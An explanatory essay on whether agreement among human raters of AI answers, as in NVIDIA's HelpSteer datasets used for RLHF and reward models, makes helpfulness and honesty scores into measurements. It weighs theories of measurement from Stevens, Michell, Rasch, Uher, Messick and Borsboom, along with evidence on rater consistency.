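# Whether rater agreement can make helpfulness and honesty ratings of AI answers into measurements

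## How ratings of AI answers are collected and turned into scores

A large language model is a program that takes a text prompt and writes an answer. Many prompts, such as requests for a summary or a travel plan, have no single correct answer, so developers pay people to read the model's answers and rate them for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers average these ratings into scores that they use to rank models. They also use the ratings in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes much of ChatGPT's success to this method.

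People often cite rater agreement as evidence that such a score measures something. For example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, take the strong agreement in their data as a sign of "good reliability". How strong this evidence is depends on how the scores were produced and what they are meant to measure.

### Rating one answer at a time

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a family of rating datasets called HelpSteer, along with the instructions its raters received. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample task from those instructions. The prompt is a short paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental, followed by a request to say, yes or no, whether the paragraph contains any religious comments. The sample gives two answers, "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph", both of which are true.

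The simplest way to score AI answers is to have a rater give each one a number. Lambert gives a typical scale from 1 (very poor, incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent, correct, clear and notably helpful). HelpSteer also has five categories but numbers them from 0 to 4, so its 4 corresponds to a 5 on Lambert's scale. In the sample task, the one-word answer and the full sentence both earn a 4 for correctness, but the one-word answer earns a 4 for helpfulness and the full sentence a 3. The guidelines do not explain why the full sentence scores lower, but presumably it is because the user had asked for a yes or a no.

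The wording that raters work from goes back to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, who define five attributes and describe every level of each. In shortened form:

| Attribute | What the rater judges | Lowest category (0) | Highest category (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Useless; misses what the user wanted | Extremely helpful; fully in the spirit of the prompt |
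| Correctness | Facts and completeness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and self-consistency | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Difficulty of the language | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length, given what the prompt calls for | As short as it can be | Lengthy, wordy or very detailed |

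Complexity and verbosity ratings describe an answer without judging its quality, so the one-word "No" gets a 0 on both without being marked as a bad answer. Helpfulness is a judgment of quality, and its middle scores are defined with words that each rater has to interpret, such as "mostly" and "partially". A 3 is "mostly helpful" with some room for improvement, a 2 is partially helpful but misses the user's overall goal, and a 1 is borderline unhelpful but still usable in a small way.

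Worked examples somewhat limit raters' freedom in choosing scores. In one, the task is to summarize a passage on blue light in two sentences, and an answer that only copies the passage's opening sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. Raters for the first HelpSteer dataset, about 200 people in the United States, also took a course that ended in a test on 35 sample answers. Wang and colleagues caution that the results probably reflect what Americans find helpful.

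In practice, the attributes overlap more than the table suggests. In the second dataset, HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings is 0.94, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted exactly from the other. This could mean that correct answers really are the helpful ones, or that raters form one overall opinion and enter it twice.

### From several ratings to one score

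In the first HelpSteer dataset, a single rater judged each answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues required at least three. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer, and the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. Each answer's score is the average of its remaining ratings.

In an invented example, three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 1. The gap is 3 points, so two more raters score it, giving 4 and 2. The average of all five ratings is 3, but the three that agree best are 4, 4 and 4, so the dataset records a score of 4 and perfect agreement.

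The team also dropped about 10% of its samples because the remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Across all stages of filtering, it discarded roughly half of the ratings it had collected. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and finally to 0.791, on a coefficient that corrects for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gain came from clearer guidance on difficult cases, which improved how people rate, and some came from removing ratings and raters that disagreed with the rest. The team removed them because contradictory ratings make poor training material, though it concedes that raters can disagree because of honest differences in taste. The final figure describes only the ratings that were kept, so a new group of raters working without the filter might not reach it.

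Such papers usually report a mean and a standard deviation. Mean helpfulness was 2.79 out of 4 in HelpSteer (standard deviation 0.98) and 2.87 in HelpSteer2 (1.27). Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger models, but the prompts had also changed, and so had the workforce, from about 200 raters to about 1,000. The difference of 0.08 supports their explanation only if both groups of raters meant the same thing by a 3.

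### Choosing between two answers

Raters can also compare the answers directly. Lambert reports that developers train mostly on such comparisons and tend to keep single-answer ratings as supplementary information. For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters first scored both answers separately, then chose from a scale running from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues left zero off the scale to keep raters from staying neutral. Raters could avoid picking a side only by marking that neither answer was valid.

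Their guidelines rank following the instructions as the most important ground for a choice, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters can still disagree about the Rudimental question. A rater who sees two correct answers with a trivial difference in style should pick "slightly better" and, with all else equal, favour the shorter answer, which gives −1. A rater who treats "yes or no" as an instruction that the second answer ignored could justify −2 or even −3. Both raters prefer the first answer, but they disagree about what the question asked for.

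The team again combined the raters' choices by averaging the three most similar and rounding to a whole number. For example, choices of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The team excluded such near-ties, which made up 22% of the samples, from training. It also excluded the tenth of the tasks on which even the three most similar choices differed by more than two points.

The dataset includes both kinds of judgment for the same pairs of answers, so the two methods can be compared. The choices correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, so for most purposes the methods agree. Yet among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time. Five categories are evidently too few to capture every difference people notice when comparing two answers side by side. Some of those differences may not be in helpfulness,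 since the guidelines for choosing also favor tidy formatting.

Choosing one answer over another doesn't show how good the chosen answer is. Lambert points out that it is often incorrect and only better than the alternative. In another sample task, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8 pm and the other is 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, the rater should reject both. Without that option, the rater would have to mark one of the wrong answers as preferred.

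### Training a reward model

People are too slow and expensive to judge all the answers that a language model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. It learns from the human judgments and then scores answers that no person has read.

A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict them. If it predicts 3.6 for the answer "No" and the raters' score was 4, its error is 0.4. Training reduces the square of that error, here 0.16, averaged over thousands of answers. The model's output can be read on the raters' scale. A model trained on choices learns only to score the preferred answer above the other, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 for the Rudimental answers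 therefore mean the same as scores of 12 and 11. In the best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained, which combined both methods, an answer scoring −15 on a standard test was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one, which no one could tell from the score alone.

### The terms of the question

Agreement is how closely different raters' ratings of the same answers match, as when two people both give "No" a 4 and the full sentence a 3. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from error. If the scores in a dataset have a variance of 1.5, and rater error accounts for 0.3 of it, reliability is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. High agreement does not guarantee high reliability. Raters who give every answer a 4 agree perfectly, but their scores do not vary and so cannot distinguish between answers.

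Scores are valid if they reflect the attribute they are said to reflect. If raters all reward long answers, their scores may have high agreement and high reliability but would be valid for length, not helpfulness.

The remaining two terms, ordinal and interval, describe types of scale. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of third place. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the attribute, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Wang and colleagues describe their ratings as ordinal, but they also average them and train on squared errors, both of which treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

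### What a score might describe

The HelpSteer2 guidelines include an example in which a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema. The answer, a long list of measures (moisturise twice a day, use mild soap, take short lukewarm baths), gets a 3 for helpfulness. That 3 might describe a feature of the answer, namely that the measures work and few important ones are missing, which a dermatologist could check against the medical literature. It might describe an effect on a user, such as relieving the eczema of someone who followed the list. Or it might describe a rater's impression that the list was sensible and fairly complete.

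The HelpSteer2 procedure records raters' impressions of the answers. More than 95% of the prompts come from a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and the team generated new answers to them for the dataset. The people who originally asked did not rate those answers, so the ratings cannot record the answers' effect on them. A rater's impression can still be good evidence about the answer or its likely effect, but someone has to show that it is.

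An honesty score can likewise describe different things. HelpSteer has no honesty scale, and its closest scale is correctness. UltraFeedback, a large dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, does have honesty ratings, on a ten-point scale and separate from truthfulness, but another language model, GPT-4, gave them. Suppose a model wrongly answers that it is 8 pm in Singapore. An honesty score might describe how the answer relates to what the model holds true. The answer was dishonest if the model had the right time available and gave another, and a mistake if it had the time wrong, but the text is identical in both cases. The score might instead describe the effect on a user, who now has a false belief and may wake someone at four in the morning. Or it might describe the impression of candour that a plain, confident sentence leaves on a rater.

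Suppose, then, that two raters each give an answer a 4 for helpfulness. What this establishes directly is that two people, working from the same instruction, picked the same category. The answer may be very helpful. Both raters may be lenient, or both may like its style. They may even have matched by luck: if each gives a 4 to half of all answers regardless of content, they will both give a 4 to any particular answer a quarter of the time. Telling these possibilities apart takes a series of checks, in this order:

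1. Set out what a scale must do for its numbers to count as measurements.
2. Say exactly what attribute the ratings are about, and find out whether raters hold a stable view of it.
3. Calculate how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.
4. Check that raters use the categories alike, so that one person's 4 is not another's 3.
5. Check that equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in the attribute.
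6. Compare helpfulness ratings with evidence of what helps people.
7. Compare honesty ratings with evidence of what the model holds true.
8. Repeat the tests on reward models, and on automated judges, which are language models that rate the answers of other models.

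## What a scale must do to count as measurement

Psychologists, physicists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about what makes numbers measurements, and they have not settled it. An Experimental Philosophy Blog overview that lists work up to 2026 calls the attempt to reconcile two of the main traditions "difficult but philosophically productive". The dispute matters for AI ratings because two raters who both give an answer a 4 have met nearly all the requirements of one account of measurement and none of another's.

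### Assigning numbers by a rule

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its example was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to sounds by how loud they seem to listeners. When the committee reported in 1940, its 19 members still disagreed. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding one sensation to another means.

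S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who had helped develop the sone scale, thought the members were really arguing about the meaning of a word. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) therefore defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale. Stevens identified a scale's type by asking how far someone could change its numbers without making it unfit for its purpose.

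| Type of scale | What the rule must establish | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact | A statistic it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Swapping any numbers | Most common category |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Changing the unit and the zero point | Mean |
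| Ratio | Also equal ratios | Length | Changing the unit | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

HelpSteer's helpfulness categories, from 0 to 4, are ordinal. Suppose one model's answers get ratings of 2, 2 and 2, and another's get 0, 1 and 4. The first model has the higher mean, 2 against 1.67. If the instructions had numbered the top category 8 instead of 4, the categories would keep their order, but the second model would have the higher mean, 3 against 2. The first model has the higher median either way, 2 against 1. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, since they often lead to useful results, but he warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal.

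The usual objection to Stevens's definition of measurement is that it is too broad. Shalizi remarks in *Measurement in Psychology* that it makes a social security number a measurement of a person. Stevens did not argue with people who found it absurd to call the mere naming of things measurement, but he kept the definition and emphasized the type of scale.

Agreement between raters is nearly enough to meet Stevens's definition of measurement, which requires only "a consistent set of rules". Raters who assigned numbers at random would not agree beyond chance, so agreement above that level is good evidence that they follow a common rule. But it doesn't show what the rule is, and raters who scored answers only by length would also meet the definition.

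### Mirroring what people observe

The representational theory of measurement sets a stricter requirement for the rule. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe the theory's aim as understanding which relationships between things lead to numbers that reflect the structure of those relationships. Length is the standard example. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or lay them end to end and find a third rod as long as the two together. Numbers represent length if the longer rod always gets the larger number and the third rod's number is the sum of the other two.

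Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, describe how to construct a scale. Researchers start from observable relations, prove that some set of numbers can represent all of them, and then prove how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers. For length, only the unit can be chosen freely, so length is measured on what Stevens calls a ratio scale.

Raters of AI answers most directly observe that one answer is better than another. Numbers can't represent that relation if it is circular. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Averaging the ranks hides the problem, because each answer has an average rank of 2 and the three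 appear to tie.

Each of these raters has a consistent ranking, and the problem comes only from combining the rankings. One scale can therefore represent all the raters only if they agree on the order. They don't need to use the same numbers. A rater who gives three answers 4, 3 and 2 puts them in the same order as one who gives them 3, 1 and 0. But agreement isn't enough, because each pair of answers might draw attention to a different quality, such as accuracy in one pair and brevity in the next. Every rater could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scale can represent those preferences.

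Real raters also make mistakes, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that the theory in its original form allows no error. A rater who reversed the order of two nearly equal answers on a second reading would therefore break the representation. The two doubt that more than a few psychological scales, if any, could meet so strict a standard.

In *Representational measurement theory* (2020), Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that representational theory recast measurement as numerical coding, and that Stevens used this to endorse psychology's claim to be a quantitative science. In Michell's view, people who measure a length discover a number that was already there rather than code the length.

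### Whether there is a quantity to measure

A page is 0.3 metres long, on the traditional view that Michell defends, because its length stands in a ratio of 0.3 to the length of a metre. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, defines measurement as the discovery or estimation of such ratios. An attribute has them only if it is a quantity, which means that its amounts meet five conditions:

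1. Any two amounts a and b are equal or differ by a third amount c, so that a = b + c or b = a + c.
2. The order of combination makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
3. Neither does the grouping: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
4. Between any two different amounts there is another.
5. The amounts form a series without gaps.

The plus sign here adds amounts of the attribute, such as lengths, and not numbers. It doesn't require physically joining objects. Joining two objects doesn't add their temperatures, for example, and the evidence that temperature is a quantity is entirely indirect.

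If helpfulness is a quantity, the gap between a partially helpful answer and a mostly helpful one is an amount of helpfulness, and can in principle be compared with the gap between a useless answer and a borderline one. But helpfulness may not be a quantity. Two answers about eczema might each improve on a third, one by adding a treatment and the other by explaining the same treatments more clearly, without the two improvements being amounts of the same thing.

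Since the hypothesis could be false, Michell argues that scientists must test it before they build instruments. Treating a procedure as measurement without that evidence is "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science". He blames Stevens for leading psychologists to overlook the question. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in the psychology library of a European university. Thirty-nine described it much as Stevens did, as assigning something to something by some rule, and none came close to the traditional definition. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell adds that courses in psychometrics, the field that studies psychological tests, leave out the mathematical work on measurement that would let students raise the question.

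Rater agreement does not help a scale pass this test. Every soldier agrees that a captain outranks a lieutenant and that a major outranks a captain, but it makes no sense to ask whether the two steps are equal amounts of rank. Raters might likewise agree completely on which answers are more helpful even if helpfulness has an order but no amounts.

### Comparisons that hold whoever does the rating

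Suppose a lenient rater gives two answers a 4 and a 3, and a strict rater gives the same answers a 2 and a 1. They disagree on the category for each answer, but both place the first answer one category above the second. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch made this kind of stability the condition for measurement. A comparison between two answers should come out the same regardless of which raters judge them and which items, such as prompts, the raters use.

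The Rasch model expresses the condition by adding separate contributions, such as those of the answer and the rater, with no term for one rater's particular reaction to one answer. Analysts can check whether real ratings fit this model. *Scientific Measurement*, an article on a website about Rasch analysis, describes this as the advantage over summing ratings, which requires assuming that only the intended attribute and the items matter. In *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Wright also favors the model because quantitative thinking is almost impossible without linearity (steps of equal size), which Stevens's definition doesn't require.

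*Objectivity*, from the same website, notes that the choice of thermometer affects neither the difference between two objects' temperatures nor the reading for each object. A stable comparison between AI answers would establish only the difference between them. Each answer's number would still depend on the raters and prompts that set the scale.

#### Does a fitting model show that there is a quantity?

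Borsboom and Mellenbergh base their reply to Michell on item response theory, a family of models that includes Rasch's. These models explain people's responses by an underlying attribute, and a higher response becomes more likely as the attribute increases.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh begin by conceding part of his case. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true score plus error and defines the true score as the average over infinitely many independent repetitions. Nobody can carry out those repetitions, so no data can contradict the definition. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also regret that researchers often add up responses and call the total a measurement without justifying it. Borsboom (2006) finds serious psychometric modelling rare throughout psychology. Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defense of psychometrics doesn't cover an average of three raters' helpfulness scores,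 because such averaging is among the practices they don't defend.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend a model that data can contradict. Item response models predict patterns of responses, and researchers regularly reject them when the patterns don't appear. Rejecting a model doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The attribute may not be a quantity, the responses may reflect two attributes instead of one, or the curve linking attribute to response may have the wrong shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis entirely by itself. Hood (2013) also rejects Michell's charge that psychometrics is a "pathological science", arguing that ordinary psychometric work, such as choosing between models, already involves a modest commitment to something real.

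Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that psychometricians don't use the test that way. He checked how six textbooks explain a model's failure to fit, and none raised the possibility that the attribute isn't a quantity. A good fit doesn't show that the attribute is a quantity either, because researchers discard items that fit badly, and attributes that are only ordinal can still produce data that fit. In an earlier study, Michell wrote attitude statements with only an ordinal structure, and the responses fitted a type of item response model almost perfectly.

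He also questions where the distances on such a scale come from. Without random error, a correct response would show only that a person's ability is at least as high as the question's difficulty, which gives their order but not the distance between them. The distances come from an assumption about how errors are distributed.

The relative sizes of the gaps between AI answers also depend on the curve a model assumes. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 99 of 100 prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve, so it puts A ahead of B by ln(75/25), or 1.1, and B ahead of C by ln(99/1), or 4.6. The second gap is 4.2 times the first. With a normal curve, the same choices make it only about 3.4 times the first. If all 100 raters had preferred A to B, neither curve would give a finite distance between them, and only their order would be left.

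Under these models, the information about distance comes from disagreement among raters. Unanimous raters produce only a ranking, which weakens the case for treating near-perfect agreement as proof of an interval scale.

A scale may not have to satisfy Rasch's condition exactly. Borsboom and Mellenbergh imagine a test question that leads some of the most intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. Such a question could be harder than another for the most able people and easier for everyone else, yet still be informative about intelligence. Similarly, doctors might mark down a simplified eczema answer that other raters like. This reversal would violate Rasch's condition, but it wouldn't make the ratings worthless. Borsboom and Mellenbergh conclude that, for people who believe the attribute exists independently of the test, exact additivity is a useful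 check but not part of the definition of measurement.

Rasch's condition requires raters to agree, apart from random slips, about how answers compare. They don't have to assign the same numbers, so they can meet the condition even if they seldom choose the same category.

### Tracing a rating back to the answer

In *Quantitative Data From Rating Scales* (2018), the psychologist Jana Uher takes her conditions for measurement from metrology, the science of measurement that physics and engineering rely on. She requires the process to depend on the object and property under study, and the result not to depend on who obtains it. Researchers can establish both through traceability, an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons that connects the result to the thing they measured and to a reference, such as a unit.

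Someone who marks "8 pm" as the wrong time in Singapore can provide such a chain. The conversion starts from the time in San Francisco and uses published time zones, so anyone can repeat it. A helpfulness rating of 3 for the eczema answer has no comparable record of which of the measures the rater noticed, how much a missing one counted, or why the rater chose "mostly helpful" over "partially helpful".

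Uher finds two breaks in the chain from the rated object to the number. Raters interpret the words and categories differently, so it is unknown how they get from the object to a category. Researchers then turn the categories into numbers without showing that the numbers fit. Rating methods, she writes, standardize "only data formats but not the actual data generation". In *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems*, Uher (2022) explains that raters have to construct a meaning for a broadly worded phrase, recall and weigh the relevant occurrences, form an overall judgment and fit it into a category. She concludes that the problems built into rating scales preclude measurement.

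Some of this applies less to AI answers than to the personality questionnaires that Uher mostly discusses. A rater has the whole answer on the screen and doesn't need to remember someone's behavior over several years. Detailed guidelines like HelpSteer's also narrow the range of interpretations, though they don't remove it.

Uher considers agreement necessary, because a measurement must not depend on who makes it, but not sufficient, because raters can agree for reasons that have little to do with the object. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Ketil Arnulf analyzed the wording of questionnaire items with language algorithms and obtained results similar to those of studies in which people gave the ratings. Part of the pattern in ratings may therefore come from the meanings of the words. The close correlation between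 helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 could have a similar source, if raters take "helpful" to imply "correct" before they read the answer.

The 2025 paper still calls for "genuine analogues of measurement" suited to what psychologists study. Paul Barrett, another contributor, doubts that generative language algorithms can solve the underlying problems.

#### Measurement as a matter of degree

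A less demanding view keeps the same two criteria. *Measurement Across the Sciences* (Mari, Wilson and Maul, 2023) proposes one framework for physics, engineering, education and psychology. In a talk about the project, Maul, Mari and Wilson define measurement as an evaluation of a property, with credibly documented results. They treat dependence on the object and independence from the person as two dimensions of quality. A result can be strong on one and weak on the other, and a weakness lowers its quality but doesn't automatically disqualify it.

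Maul, Mari and Wilson (2019) also think that psychology can achieve traceability. In *Intersubjectivity of measurement across the sciences*, they allow the chain of calibrations to end in a set of reference properties instead of a unit. For AI ratings, this could mean a fixed collection of answers with known scores, like those in the HelpSteer raters' entry test. A developer could have raters score these answers throughout a project to check that a 3 still means the same thing.

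This would make ratings more comparable between raters, but the reference scores need their own support. If the people who wrote the guidelines chose those scores by judgment, the chain leads back to that judgment rather than to anything that helped a user. A graded standard also sets no minimum for documentation, so a team could report excellent agreement and very little about the object and still call its scores measurements. On this account, agreement is part of the evidence because it bears on whether scores are independent of the rater, but showing that they depend on the object requires a different kind of evidence.

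### Whether the scores support what people conclude from them

Metrology does not cover what to do with the scores. That question was central for Samuel Messick, an American psychologist whose 1989 chapter on validity became a standard reference in educational testing. He treated validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them.

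The same helpfulness ratings could then be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. If a developer wants to know which of two travel plans American readers prefer, agreement among American raters provides much of the evidence it needs. If the developer wants to claim that its model's eczema advice helps patients, the same agreement is weak evidence, and most of the support has to come from dermatologists or patients.

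Denny Borsboom and his colleagues object that this confuses whether a test measures an attribute with whether people have good grounds for using it. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh offer a simpler definition: a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the statement that its scores measure that attribute is true. What makes the statement true depends on what "measure" means, and they show that the representational theory, classical test theory and item response theory each give the word a different meaning.

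In a 2004 paper, the same three authors preferred the meaning that requires the attribute to exist and variations in it to cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this requirement because heat makes the mercury expand. To test whether helpfulness ratings meet it, researchers could replace an important treatment in the eczema answer with a useless one of the same length and tone, and separately add a sentence of harmless padding to the original answer. If the ratings depend on helpfulness, they should fall after the first change and stay about the same after the second.

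Agreement is part of the evidence here too. When raters who work independently agree beyond chance, their ratings must have a common cause. It could be the helpfulness of the answer, its length, or a course they all took. Only a test that separates these possibilities can identify the cause.

The causal requirement also has a weak point, because it assumes that a single attribute causes the ratings. Uher argues that researchers construct abstract concepts such as personality, and that calling them "latent" misleads people into treating them as real entities inside a person. Helpfulness may also be a constructed concept. If the word only summarizes correctness, completeness and clarity, then those qualities cause the ratings, and when two groups of raters weigh them differently, their disagreement is not error about a single attribute.

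### The conditions and their tests

A team that calls its helpfulness scores measurements needs to say which of these conditions it claims they meet, because each condition requires a different test.

| Account | Condition | Test that bears on it | Role of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | Raters assign numbers by a consistent rule | Identify the rule and the changes to the numbers that it allows | Part of the evidence, and nearly all he asks for |
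| Representational theory | Numbers mirror relations that people observe | Look for circles and other inconsistencies in raters' comparisons | Necessary for a shared scale, but only on order |
| Michell | The attribute is a quantity | Look for evidence that differences in the attribute are themselves amounts | Nothing |
| Rasch | Comparisons hold for all raters and items | Fit the model, then repeat the comparison with other raters and prompts | Necessary for comparisons, but not for exact numbers |
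| Uher | Results depend on the object, not the person, and are traceable | Reconstruct the path from the answer to the rating and to a reference | Necessary, but not sufficient |
| Mari and colleagues | Credible documentation of both dependence on the object and independence from the person | Compare ratings with reference answers, and check where the reference scores came from | Part of the evidence, for independence from the person |
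| Messick | Evidence supports the intended use | Check the particular conclusions and decisions that people base on the scores | Part of the evidence, with a weight that depends on the use |
| Borsboom and colleagues | The attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores | Change the attribute alone and see whether the ratings follow | Part of the evidence, for a common cause of some kind |

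## Deciding what is rated and whether raters hold a stable view of it

Before a developer calculates agreement, it has to decide whether its raters are judging the answer or reporting their own impressions of it. Suppose two raters give the eczema answer a 3 and a 1 for helpfulness. If they are judging the answer, at least one of them is mistaken, and careful raters should come to agree. If they are reporting impressions, both can be right, and neither rating can confirm or correct the other.

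A rating question can be about the rater's impression ("How much do you like this answer?") or about the answer itself ("Is this answer accurate?"), but the wording doesn't always make clear which. HelpSteer describes a 3 as "mostly helpful", which could be either.

### A scale for one reader's impression

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, explicitly chose to measure raters' impressions. Their questionnaire on hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false, unsupported or misleading, records what they call perceived reliability. It has ten statements, one favorable and one unfavorable for each of five attributes: factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptiveness, and responsiveness to the user's guidance. For accuracy, the statements are "The response was factually reliable" and "The LLM frequently generated false or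 fabricated information".

Users mark each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The score for a pair is the mark for the favorable statement minus the mark for the unfavorable one, divided by 4, so marks of 2 and −1 give 0.75. A user who strongly agrees with both accuracy statements scores 0, and so does one who marks neutral for both. To tell these users apart, the team also adds the two marks and divides by 4, which gives 1 for the first user and 0 for the second.

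In the team's study, 193 adults without professional AI experience each tried two of five commercial systems and filled in the questionnaire after each, giving 386 evaluations. They wrote their own prompts, at least three on subjects they knew and at least three traps, such as a request to describe the career of an invented chemist.

Only the person who held a conversation rated it. Müller and colleagues argue that a second rater couldn't supply the same judgment, because someone watching another person's session can report only their own impression. They therefore reject agreement between raters as a test of this scale and rely on internal consistency, which is how strongly responses to the ten statements correlate. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) similarly say in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement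 is not necessarily meaningful when raters report preferences.

#### What would show that the scale measures an impression?

If raters needn't agree, a developer needs other evidence, and internal consistency provides little of it. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.40 give 4/4.6, or 0.87. Users can reach that figure without telling the five attributes apart. Someone who marked every statement out of annoyance with the system, or out of distrust of all machines, would be perfectly consistent. The trap prompts also spread the scores out, which the team acknowledges favors a higher alpha than ordinary use would give.

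The evidence would be stronger if the same user reread the conversation a few days later and gave about the same score. It would also be stronger if scores for source reliability fell when a researcher inserted an invented reference, or if users who gave a system low scores for its sources checked those sources more often. Müller and colleagues have not yet tested whether scores are stable over time, or whether they differ from a user's general trust in automation.

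Additional raters would still be useful, although not for correcting the first. If twenty people rate the same conversation, the spread of their scores shows how much a score depends on the reader rather than the text. A developer needs to know this before it claims that users in general find one model more reliable than another.

The team also treats the scores as more than impressions. Most of the statements are claims about the output that a fact-checker could confirm or refute. For a future study, the team proposes comparing scores with expert fact-checks of at least 200 conversations, and renaming or restructuring the scale if the correlation is below 0.20. This comparison makes sense only if the impressions are supposed to be evidence about the output. Agreement then matters again, because two readers who disagree about whether a conversation contains an invented source can't both be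 right. A developer can't excuse disagreement by saying that ratings are personal and then present their average as a fact about the model. Müller and colleagues avoid this mistake by interpreting a high score only as showing that users judged the output reliable under the conditions of the study.

### Whether a rater gives the same rating twice

Whichever of the two a developer chooses, a rater who sees the same answer again should give it about the same rating. Researchers seldom test this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language and computing, reported such a test. Many of those papers collected no ratings, so the rate among papers that did is higher, but one of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone had ever run the test.

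*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them, so the ratings were clearly personal preferences. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68%). When they had first called an answer "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time. For "slightly better", the rate was 58.6% (17 of 29), which is too few comparisons to rule out chance. The team then tested its models only on the "much better" pairs.

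If raters repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, two raters can often disagree even when they have the same preferences. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference for each pair of answers and each choice matches it 80% of the time. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two raters with identical preferences would therefore also agree only 68% of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists published agreement rates of 63% for helpful and harmless answers and 73 to 77% for summaries. Without repeat rates for the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people.

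Raters learn, so a changed rating may be an improvement rather than an error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence before and after a larger annotation task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442 on a chance-corrected coefficient, while agreement between different raters was 0.319 and 0.327 in the two rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time, and their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores. They may have come to share an understanding of the scale. Raters should therefore finish their training before a repeat test begins.

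### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Some raters may have no opinion on what they are rating. In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that RLHF treats raters' responses as preferences without checking that they are. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People also form constructed preferences, which they assemble on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, they choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than "10% mortality rate".

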